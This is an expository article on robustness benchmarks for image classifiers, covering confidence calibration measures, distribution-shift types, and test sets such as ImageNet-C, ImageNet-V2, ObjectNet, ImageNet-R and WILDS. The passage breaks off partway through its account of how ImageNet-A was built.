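# Robustness Benchmarks for Image Classifiers: Accuracy and Uncertainty under Distribution Shift

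## Image classifiers, distribution shift and confidence

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks trained on a large set of labelled examples. Researchers usually test them on new pictures from the same source as the training examples. Robustness benchmarks are test sets made to differ from the training examples, with blurred photographs, drawings, or objects seen from odd angles, and they measure how accurate a classifier remains on such pictures. A classifier also gives a probability with each answer, and the reliability of those probabilities on unfamiliar pictures is a separate question from accuracy.

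### From pixels to a confidence score

The input is a grid of pixels, and the network turns it into K numbers, one for each class on its list. Researchers call these numbers logits. A higher logit means that the network favours that class more, but logits have no fixed scale, so a formula called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

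Here $z_k$ is the logit for class k. Suppose a three-class network gives a picture the logits 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. Softmax turns them into probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The network predicts "cat", and its confidence is the largest probability, 84.4%.

Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 2 keeps the answer "cat" and the order of the classes the same, but raises the confidence to 98.0%. The formula doesn't tie either confidence figure to how often the network is right about cats. Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides every logit by one constant to adjust the confidence without changing the answer. Softmax also divides all the probability among the listed classes, with nothing left for "none of these". Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained to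 read handwritten digits. Its average confidence in the digit it predicted was 91%.

### ImageNet-1k and top-1 accuracy

The standard test for image classifiers comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures organised by the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database of English. From 2010 a yearly contest used a subset with 1,000 classes, and the 2012 version of that subset became the fixed benchmark known as ImageNet-1k. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give its size as 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. Some classes are very fine-grained, including 120 breeds of dog.

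ImageNet's organisers queried image search engines with the name and synonyms of each class, in English and in translation. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then voted on whether each image showed the class, and the organisers kept an image only if a convincing majority voted yes. Hard classes such as Burmese cat needed more votes than easy ones such as cat. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, though later audits of ImageNet found many more doubtful ones. Each image has a single label, even if it shows several objects.

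Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the class with the highest predicted probability matches the label. The ImageNet contest used a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which counts a mistake only when the label is missing from the five most probable classes. Because the test labels were secret, researchers came to report results on the validation images instead. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the widely used VGG networks, did so for most of its experiments. "ImageNet accuracy" now normally means top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 validation images.

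According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the contest's winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with roughly 5% for a trained human, and the classification track then closed. But the validation pictures were collected with the same search engines and voting procedure as the training pictures, so a low error on them does not show how well the same network would do on pictures that someone else gathered differently.

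### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the images used to train a model and the images it is later applied to. In the usual notation, p(x, y) is the joint distribution of images x and labels y in training, and q(x, y) is the joint distribution in testing or use. A joint distribution can be factored as p(x)p(y|x) or as p(y)p(x|y). The textbook kinds of shift each change one factor and keep the other fixed. The definitions in this table follow *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025).

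| What changes | Usual name | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of the images | Covariate shift | q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y\|x) = p(y\|x) | A model that learned from daytime pictures runs at night |
| Frequency of the classes | Prior probability shift, or label shift | q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x\|y) = p(x\|y) | A wildlife camera moves from a forest full of deer to one full of elk |
| Relation between image and label | Concept shift | q(y\|x) ≠ p(y\|x), while q(x) = p(x) | The same picture of a ball counts as "football" in one country and not in another |

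The night-time example comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). Most robustness benchmarks test changes in appearance, since a person would still give the picture the same label.

A change in class frequencies is easier to overlook because each picture may look familiar, but it can still make the model's probabilities wrong. By Bayes' rule, the correct probability for a class after such a shift is proportional to p(y|x) · q(y)/p(y), where p is the training distribution and q is the new one. Suppose a camera model trained on equal numbers of deer and elk gives a blurry animal an 80% probability of being a deer, which was correct for such animals in training. In a valley where 90% of the animals are elk, the deer's weight is 0.8 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.16 and the elk's is 0.2 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.36. The correct probability for "deer" is now 0.16/(0.16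 + 0.36), or about 31%, but the model still outputs 80%.

Concept shift can occur even in benchmarks of object photographs, when a new team applies slightly different labelling rules. Some of the lost accuracy then comes from the change in rules rather than from the pictures. Real shifts usually combine several kinds of change. A new camera site, for example, may change the lighting, the mix of animals and the person doing the labelling at once.

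### Two senses of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers often call an image "out-of-distribution", or OOD, when it differs from the training images. The term covers two situations that call for opposite behaviour. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with a driving system trained on sunny scenes. The classifier should still recognise a car in the snow. But if its list of classes doesn't include deer, the system should reject a picture of a deer, because any class the classifier chose would be wrong.

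The car in the snow is a shifted image, and the deer is an unknown-class image. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats changed appearance and new classes as separate axes, so an image can have either or both, as with a deer at night. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, observes that work on robustness mostly changes the appearance and keeps the classes the same, whereas work on detection introduces new classes. The term "label shift" usually means changed class frequencies, but some authors also use it for new classes.

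Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) argue in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* that an unseen subtype of a known class falls awkwardly between the two senses, because its label is on the list, as with a car in the snow, but the object is of a new kind and the photograph itself may be ordinary. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine a classifier that has to tell apes from bears. A picture of a meerkat or a house number belongs to neither class, but "ape" is still the right answer for a kind of ape that was absent from the training pictures.

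### What people want from a confidence score

A confidence score is useful because a person or another system acts on it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when the camera network's confidence is low, and a diagnosis system that passes low-confidence cases to a doctor. Such systems can catch a low-confidence error by taking some time for a second check, but they act on a high-confidence error without one. For this reason, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) ranks overconfidence (average confidence above accuracy) as worse than underconfidence (average confidence below accuracy).

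Confidence scores should therefore meet three separate requirements. The first is calibration, meaning that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The second is error ranking, meaning that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever the values. The third is low confidence on images from unknown classes, since no answer to them can be right.

Whether confidence scores need to be calibrated depends on how they are used. Jaeger and colleagues argue that filtering answers with a cut-off requires good ranking but no calibration. A user can choose the cut-off on labelled images, so that it discards 20% of answers or leaves at most 5% errors, without reading the scores as probabilities. That seems right, but the cut-off's reliability depends on the images used to choose it. When Jaeger and colleagues set cut-offs on ordinary images and then corrupted the test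 images, the error-rate guarantees began to fail. Calibration is essential when a person reads the score or another program combines it with other probabilities.

### How researchers measure it

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the true label and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. In a finite test set few answers share exactly the same confidence, so one has to group them. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n predictions into M bins of equal width by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

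$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Zero is the best value. The absolute value hides the direction of the error, so it helps to look at average confidence minus accuracy as well. (ECE is never smaller than the size of that difference. It can be larger, because a model may be overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others.)

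The Brier score needs no bins. It is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth, summed over the classes and averaged over N images:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K}(p_{ic} - y_{ic})^2$$

Here $p_{ic}$ is the probability the model assigns to class c for image i, and $y_{ic}$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. The score runs from 0 (best) to 2. Some authors, including Valdenegro-Toro, also divide by the number of classes, which makes every ImageNet-1k score a thousand times smaller, so scores from two papers are directly comparable only if both use the same formula.

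The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that only the true probabilities give the best expected score. With two classes, if the true chance of a class is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is 2[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²], and setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives p = q. The drawback, as Jaeger and colleagues point out, is that the score mixes calibration with ranking. When it improves, one can't tell from the score alone which of the two got better.

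The usual measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores get 50% and perfect separation gets 100%. For unknown-class images, AUROC compares a random image of a listed class with a random image of something else in the same way.

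AUROC does not penalize a model for how many errors it makes, so it can mislead when used to compare models. Jaeger and colleagues show that a change in training that adds easily detected errors can raise AUROC while making the classifier worse. The risk-coverage curve avoids this problem. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses it for classifiers that may abstain. Coverage is the share of images that the classifier answers, and risk is, in the simplest case, the error rate among those answers. As the confidence threshold rises, coverage falls, and risk also falls if confidence ranks the answers well. The area under this curve, where lower is better, reflects both accuracy and ranking, and Jaeger and colleagues recommend it as the main score for error detection.

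### Ten predictions, two models

Two invented models sort ten pictures into cats and dogs. Both get the first seven right and the last three wrong.

| Image | Answer of both models | Confidence of model A | Confidence of model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 70% | 99% |
| 2 | right | 70% | 99% |
| 3 | right | 70% | 98% |
| 4 | right | 70% | 98% |
| 5 | right | 70% | 98% |
| 6 | right | 70% | 97% |
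| 7 | right | 70% | 97% |
| 8 | wrong | 70% | 93% |
| 9 | wrong | 70% | 92% |
| 10 | wrong | 70% | 91% |

Suppose two models are each 70% accurate and ECE is computed with ten bins. Model A's predictions all fall into one bin and have an average confidence of 70%, so its ECE is zero. Model B's predictions all fall into the 90% to 100% bin and have an average confidence of 96.2%, so its ECE is 26.2 percentage points.

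AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. In model B the right answer has the higher confidence in all 21, so AUROC is 100%. In model A every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 10.5 out of 21, or 50%, which is no better than chance.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
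|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| ECE (ten bins) | 0 points | 26.2 points |
| AUROC | 50% | 100% |
| Brier score | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Error rate when answering only seven of the ten | 30% on average | 0% |

Model A has the better Brier score. But model B is the better choice for someone who can send three pictures in ten to a human, because its three least confident answers are exactly its three errors, while model A's confidence scores don't indicate which three to send.

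Model B is also easier to repair. Applying a function that lowers all its scores can reduce the ECE while preserving their order. Model A's ten scores are equal, so applying any function to them still gives ten equal scores. Su and colleagues likewise find that rescaling confidence can't restore a lost ranking in real networks. However, model B can't be perfect in both calibration and ranking, because strict calibration would require 0% confidence on its wrong answers, and the larger of two softmax probabilities is always at least 50%.

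The ECE depends somewhat on the number of bins. With fifteen bins instead of ten, images 8 to 10 fall in a bin of their own, with 92% confidence and no correct answers, and the other seven become slightly underconfident. The ECE rises to 29.0 points, even though the predictions are the same.

Some real networks behave much like model B. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and it misclassified about 5% of the test images. Its average confidence on those errors was 80%, a very poor estimate of the probability of being right, but the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 93%. Even the random noise that the digit reader classified as digits with 91% confidence mostly scored lower than real digits, with an AUROC of 90%.

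## Test sets made by corrupting, re-collecting or restyling images

Researchers have made shifted test sets for ImageNet classifiers by degrading the validation photographs, collecting a second set in the same way, and finding unusual views or drawings of the same kinds of object. For practical uses such as tumour detection, they have also tested classifiers on images from hospitals or cameras left out of the training data. The meaning of a drop in accuracy depends on what the researchers changed and what they kept the same.

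| Test set | Pictures | ImageNet classes covered | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 50,000, each in 75 versions | 1,000 | Image quality | The photographs and their labels |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | The photographs and the people who checked them | Source website, search queries, instructions |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 in the shared classes | 113 | Rotation, viewpoint, background | Real photographs of real objects |
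| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | Colour and texture | List of classes, pictures per class |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Artistic style and material | Class names |

The scores below date from 2019 to 2021 and are mostly for networks trained on ImageNet alone. Models trained on web images have since done far better on several of these sets, so researchers have built newer corruption tests such as LAION-C.

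### Corrupting the validation photographs

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruption algorithms to the ImageNet validation images. Three add noise, four add blur, and four imitate snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The other four alter contrast, stretch small regions, pixelate the image or compress it as a JPEG. Each corruption has five levels of severity, from barely noticeable to strong enough to make the image nearly unrecognisable. The algorithms use randomness where possible, so the fog, for example, varies between images.

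The rules discourage training on these corruptions because the aim is to test a network on types of damage that were not in its training data. Four other corruptions, including speckle noise and spatter resembling rain or mud on the lens, are available for tuning.

Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. For a network f and a corruption c, the corruption error is

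$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the top-1 error rate at severity s. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually written as a percentage.

Gaussian noise resembles the grain that appears in low light. With this noise, AlexNet's error rate averages 88.6% over the five severities. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015 that became the usual baseline in this field, averages about 70.9%, so its corruption error is 70.9/88.6, or 80%. Its corruption error is lowest for brightness (57%) and highest for frosted-glass blur (89%), and its mCE is 76.7%.

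ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% measures its errors relative to AlexNet's. Multiplying AlexNet's errors back in gives a raw error rate of about 61% over all 75 conditions, against 23.9% on clean photographs. An mCE can exceed 100%, as it does for SqueezeNet, a small network that scored 104.4%. Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives easy corruptions more weight. Cutting the error rate by five percentage points lowers the corruption error by 8.8 points for brightness, where AlexNet's error is 56.5%, but by only 5.4 points for impulse noise, where it is 92.3%.

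A network can lower its mCE just by being more accurate on all pictures. To measure the damage done by the corruption itself, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract each network's clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \bigl(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\mathrm{clean}}^f\bigr)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \bigl(E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}} - E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}\bigr)}$$

Gaussian noise raises ResNet-50's error from 23.9% to 70.9%, an increase of 47.0 points, and AlexNet's from 43.5% to 88.6%, an increase of 45.1 points. ResNet-50's increase is therefore 104% of AlexNet's. Over all 15 corruptions, the corresponding figure is 105%. By this measure, robustness to corruption was about the same after three years of better architectures.

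Some other designs did better than expected from their clean accuracy. DenseNet-121 has a higher error rate on clean photographs (25.6%) than ResNet-50 but a lower mCE (73.4%), and its relative mCE is 92.8%. ResNeXt-101, a much larger network, has an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

Training on ordinary photographs together with copies repainted in the style of artworks also helped, lowering a ResNet-50's mCE to 69.3%. Denoising the test pictures instead raised the mCE to 82.1%. Hendrycks and Dietterich think the denoising algorithm removed fine detail from pictures that had no noise, a problem that wouldn't have shown up in a test made only of noisy pictures.

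*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has no rotated, shifted or partly hidden objects. Hendrycks and Dietterich included small rotations and shifts in a companion set, ImageNet-P, which measures how often a network's prediction changes between nearly identical frames. When an object gradually changed size, a ResNet-18's top prediction changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

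The corruptions are also artificial, and in 2019 it was unclear whether they were a good proxy for real ones. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected 1,000 photographs that were blurry when their owners uploaded them. Every method that had helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. This is good evidence that artificial blur is a useful proxy for real blur, but little evidence about snow or fog.

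In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 classifiers on ImageNet photographs that a camera had recaptured from a screen or a paper print. For each classifier, they took the pictures it got right when clean and ranked them by the probability it gave the true class under synthetic corruption. The 20% of pictures with the lowest probabilities contained on average 67% of the failures on mild screen recaptures and 45% of those on mild print recaptures. Ranking by confidence on the clean picture found 58% and 36%. Synthetic corruptions therefore help predict which pictures will fail, but most of the failures on mild prints were outside the lowest-ranked 20%.

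### Collecting the test set again

Corrupted test sets reuse the original validation photographs. By 2019 researchers had been choosing models by their scores on those photographs for years, and many suspected that the scores had become inflated. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by following the original procedure to build a new validation set. They took Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period to the originals and showed them to Mechanical Turk workers in grids of 48, with nearly the same instructions.

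At least ten workers saw each photograph, and its selection frequency is the share of them who picked it as an example of its class. Recht and colleagues mixed some of the old validation photographs into the grids to estimate how selection frequencies were distributed in each class. They then drew ten new photographs per class to match that distribution. If 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range.

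Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet-V2. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is about one point.

Years of tuning on the old test photographs probably don't explain the drop in accuracy either. If they did, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had the most opportunity to fit those photographs. Instead, they lost slightly less than older models, and the ranking of models barely changed. Recht and colleagues note that tuning might still have inflated all the models' scores by about the same amount.

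They suspected the choice of pictures instead, and built two more sets from the same pool with stricter selection. They removed mislabelled pictures from all three sets by hand.

| How they chose ten pictures per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old validation set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any picture with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
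| The ten with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changes accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the whole range among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. A researcher could therefore make ImageNet classifiers score higher or lower than their official results, using correctly labelled pictures from a single website.

The matched set was supposed to be as easy as the original. Its average selection frequency was 0.73, against 0.71 for the original, yet classifiers' accuracy fell by almost 12 points. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that the matching was flawed because ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how many people would pick an image.

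They use coins to explain the problem. Suppose one pile holds rigged coins that always land heads and another holds fair coins. Someone looks for fair coins that match the rigged ones by flipping each coin in the fair pile ten times and keeping those that land heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand passes. Its recorded flips match a rigged coin's, but it's still fair, and ten more flips would probably include tails.

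The old validation pictures had already passed a quality filter, whereas the new Flickr pool contained many poor candidates. If seven in ten workers pick a Flickr picture, there is a fair chance that this score overstates its quality, while the same score is more likely to understate the quality of an old validation picture. Matching old and new pictures on their measured scores therefore pairs good old pictures with slightly worse new ones, even though the measurements are right on average.

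Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple model. If true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the Flickr pool and Beta(α + 1, β) in ImageNet, and n workers rate each picture, the replica follows the mixture

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\mathrm{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\mathrm{Flickr}}$$

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 71% of the replica looks like ImageNet and 29% looks like the unfiltered pool. Adding workers reduces the 29%, but no finite number of workers brings it to zero.

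To check the real data, Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to 40 new workers per picture. The average selection frequency was now 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set, which had previously led by two points, trailed by 4.5. They found similar evidence in the first study's raw data, where the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points when they repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten.

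They then estimated what accuracy on ImageNet-V2 would be if its true selection frequencies matched the old set's. Reweighting the pictures by the new measurements cut the average accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. The new measurements are also noisy, and correcting for this with the jackknife, a standard statistical method, reduced the gap to 4.6 points. Modeling the noise explicitly gave a gap of 3.6 ± 1.5 points. By this last estimate, 8.1 of the 11.7 points come from pictures that people find harder to match to their label.

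The estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distributions, although Engstrom and colleagues got similar results when they varied it. They left out two effects that would probably shrink the gap further: some workers select more images than others regardless of what they are shown, and the old images had passed two rounds of human judgement in different years, while the new ones had passed only one.

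The correction changes the explanation of the drop but not the measured accuracies. Recht and colleagues had already concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and both groups found that classifiers do worse on pictures that fewer people select. The reply mainly weakens the claim that accuracy collapses on a faithful copy of the test set. Neither study identifies what makes the harder pictures hard, though Recht and colleagues suggest object size, photo filters and unusual poses as possible causes.

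### Unusual views of household objects

Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet in 2019 to control the pose and setting of the objects in a test set. People photographed household objects in their own homes, following instructions on how to turn the object, where to hold the camera and which room to use. A classifier trained on web photos can learn to rely on chairs standing upright in tidy rooms, as they usually do there, whereas a chair in ObjectNet may lie on its side on a bathroom floor.

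According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the best recognition models of the time did about 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. ObjectNet's objects had to be movable, easy to find, sturdy and safe, so the set has almost no animals or vehicles. Its licence forbids training on the images.

*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) and its later version, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), argue that part of the drop might come from clutter rather than odd angles, because many ObjectNet pictures show several objects, while ImageNet models learn mostly from pictures of single objects. A model that answers "chair" for a picture of a teapot on a chair gets no credit, though it has recognised something in the picture. To separate the two effects, the researchers drew boxes around the labelled objects and tested models on the cropped pictures.

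The objection seems fair about the cause. ObjectNet's instructions control rotation, viewpoint and background but not the other objects in the room, and the dataset doesn't list which of those appear in each picture. Clutter is still part of the problem for someone who wants a classifier to work in real homes.

### Sketches, toys and embroidery

ImageNet's original instructions told workers to accept photographs only, without paintings or drawings. Two later test sets collect what those instructions excluded.

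Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, made ImageNet-Sketch by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name and limiting the results to black and white. They removed wrong pictures by hand, then added flipped and rotated copies to any class with fewer than 50 left to bring it up to 50. AlexNet classified 12.0% of the sketches correctly. It labelled an Afghan hound a mop with 74% confidence, probably because the drawn fur looks like a mop.

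Wang and colleagues suspected that networks rely too much on small patches of texture. Their training method penalises a network whenever a single patch is enough to predict the class, but it raised accuracy on sketches only to 13.1%. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) passed training pictures through random filters, which scramble fine texture but keep the outlines. This raised an AlexNet's accuracy on sketches from 10.3% to 18.1%, and training one on pictures repainted in artistic styles gave 17.6%. Disturbing texture during training helps, but these networks still misclassified more than four in five sketches.

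ImageNet-R covers a wider range of renditions, including cartoons, graffiti, origami, tattoos, plush toys, sculptures, video-game graphics and drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues found most of the pictures on Flickr, and Mechanical Turk workers and then graduate students checked them. They chose 200 classes for which renditions are common and mistakes would be obvious, so the test does not require distinguishing Norwich terriers from Norfolk terriers. ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs of these classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

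Both sets show that classifiers' ability to recognize objects in photographs carries over poorly to depictions that people recognize easily. They are less useful for explaining why, because a depiction can differ from a photograph in several ways at once. A cartoon strawberry has a different texture from a real one, but it may also have a different shape or added features such as a face.

### Methods that help on one shift and fail on another

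Much of *The Many Faces of Robustness* compares training methods across several kinds of shift. Besides the renditions, Hendrycks and colleagues used cropped Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts, which a network had to sort into 20 types of business. The training pictures were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system. Each shifted test set changed only the camera, the year or the country.

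A ResNet-50's error rate stayed between 27% and 29% when the test pictures came from an older camera or an earlier year, but it doubled when they came from France. The table gives error rates for networks trained with different kinds of data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training pictures.

| ResNet-50 trained with | Ordinary photographs, 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Shopfronts, North America | Shopfronts, France |
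|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special augmentation | 7.9% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
| Style transfer (repainting in artistic styles) | 8.9% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| AugMix (random mixtures of simple edits) | 7.1% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
| DeepAugment (distortion by a deliberately damaged neural network) | 7.5% | 57.8% | 30.5% | 59.1% |

DeepAugment is the best single method on renditions but one of the two worst on French shopfronts. Combined with AugMix, it reduced the error on ImageNet-R to 53.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that augmentation mainly stops networks from relying on texture, which renditions change. French shops differ in architecture and design, and a network does not learn those differences from North American shops with scrambled textures.

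They summarise the other comparisons in a table they call highly simplified. Its last column covers DeepFashion Remixed, a clothing test that varies the item's size, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom.

| Method | ImageNet-C and real blur | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger networks | helped | helped | little effect |
| Varied augmentation | helped | helped | little effect |
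| Self-attention (layers that relate distant parts of a picture) | helped | little effect | little effect |
| Pretraining on about ten times more labelled pictures | helped | little effect | little effect |

In the clothing column, "little effect" means little effect beyond what ordinary accuracy explains. Pretraining raised both that column's score and the score on ordinary clothing pictures by 3.2 points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

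A report of robustness needs to give the error rates on both ordinary photographs and renditions, because the gap between them can be misleading on its own. One network in the comparison had undergone adversarial training, in which it learns from images with tiny changes designed to make it misclassify them. Its error rate rose by only 43.5 percentage points from ordinary photographs to renditions, the smallest rise of any network. But it had the highest error rate on both, at 25.1% for ordinary photographs and 68.6% for renditions.

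More training data had a far larger effect in one case. A ResNeXt-101 pretrained on about a billion Instagram images had an error rate of 24.2% on ImageNet-R, against 57.5% for the same network without that pretraining. However, Instagram contains many drawings and toys, and Hendrycks and colleagues could not examine the pretraining images, so they couldn't tell whether ImageNet-R was still a distribution shift for that network.

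### Holding back hospitals, cameras and years

Test sets built around ImageNet, such as sketches of its 1,000 classes, don't represent the tasks classifiers are used for in practice. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets from practical applications. Six contain images, and the others contain molecules, online comments, product reviews and computer code. Each dataset has its own training set, so WILDS tests training methods rather than finished ImageNet models.

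Every example belongs to a domain, such as the hospital or camera it came from. Koh and colleagues write the training data as a mixture of domains,

$$P^{\mathrm{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\mathrm{train}} P_d$$

where $P_d$ is the distribution of examples in domain d and $q_d$ is its share. The test data mix the domains in different shares. In domain generalisation, the test domains have a share of zero in training, so the model has never seen them. In subpopulation shift, the model has seen every test domain, but perhaps only a little of some.

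In Camelyon17-WILDS, a model classifies small patches of microscope images of lymph-node tissue by whether they contain tumour. The slides come from five hospitals, and the test slides come from one that is not in the training set. Earlier work suggests that most of the variation comes from differences in how laboratories stain their slides.

iWildCam2020-WILDS has 203,029 photographs from 323 motion-triggered wildlife cameras, known as camera traps. The model must recognise 182 species in photographs from cameras not used in training. Cameras differ in lighting, vegetation, viewing angle and the mix of animals they photograph. The score is macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms for each species and then averages over species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

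In FMoW-WILDS, a model sorts satellite images into 62 kinds of building or land use. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards, and the score is the model's accuracy in the region where it does worst. A standard model reached 55.3% on test images from the Americas and 32.8% on those from Africa, which contributes far fewer training images. Overall accuracy could hide this gap, since it would be 53% if nine in ten test images came from the Americas and the rest from Africa.

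On all ten datasets, models trained in the standard way scored clearly lower under the shift than on data like the training set. Existing methods designed to handle distribution shift did not close the gap. The problem with French shopfronts was also not an isolated case, as Koh and colleagues cite a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

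Drops in accuracy are harder to explain when the shift is realistic. A new hospital may differ in its patients and microscopes as well as its stains, and the drop doesn't show how much each difference contributes. The collection also can't show how common harmful shifts are, because Koh and colleagues kept only datasets on which the shift substantially reduced accuracy. They list several that they left out because accuracy held up, including one that tests object recognition in driving scenes from different places.

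## Photographs selected because a classifier gets them wrong

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, selected individually for their difficulty, much as Koh and colleagues selected whole datasets. The two classifiers used to filter the photographs misclassified all of them. This method, called adversarial filtration, builds a test set from unmodified images by keeping those that a fixed model misclassifies.

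*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) borrowed the method from language research, where researchers used it to remove the easiest examples from a dataset. The paper went further and kept only the hardest photographs. ImageNet's test photographs tend to be simple close-ups, and a network may classify many of them from a spurious feature, a cue that often appears with a class in the training data but does not define it. For example, it may label a cow correctly because of the green pasture behind it. Removing every photograph that a network classifies correctly also removes those it gets right because of spurious features.

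### Building the set

Hendrycks and colleagues first chose 200 of the 1,000 classes so that confusing any two would be an egregious error, such as calling a Persian cat a candle. They avoided rare classes (snow leopard), classes whose objects had changed a lot since 2012 (iPod), coarse classes (spiral), common backdrops (valley) and classes that overlap with each other (bee and honeycomb).

They then downloaded photographs for each class from iNaturalist, a website where people post and identify photos of wildlife, and from Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Users' labels and tags served as provisional labels. ImageNet's test set had too few photographs, because filtering would have left some classes with none.

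The filter consisted of two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-1k. One was then trained further on the 200 classes alone, and for the other, the researchers used only the 200 relevant logits. They removed a photograph if either network classified any of its ten crops correctly. They also removed near misses, where either network gave the true class more than 15% confidence.

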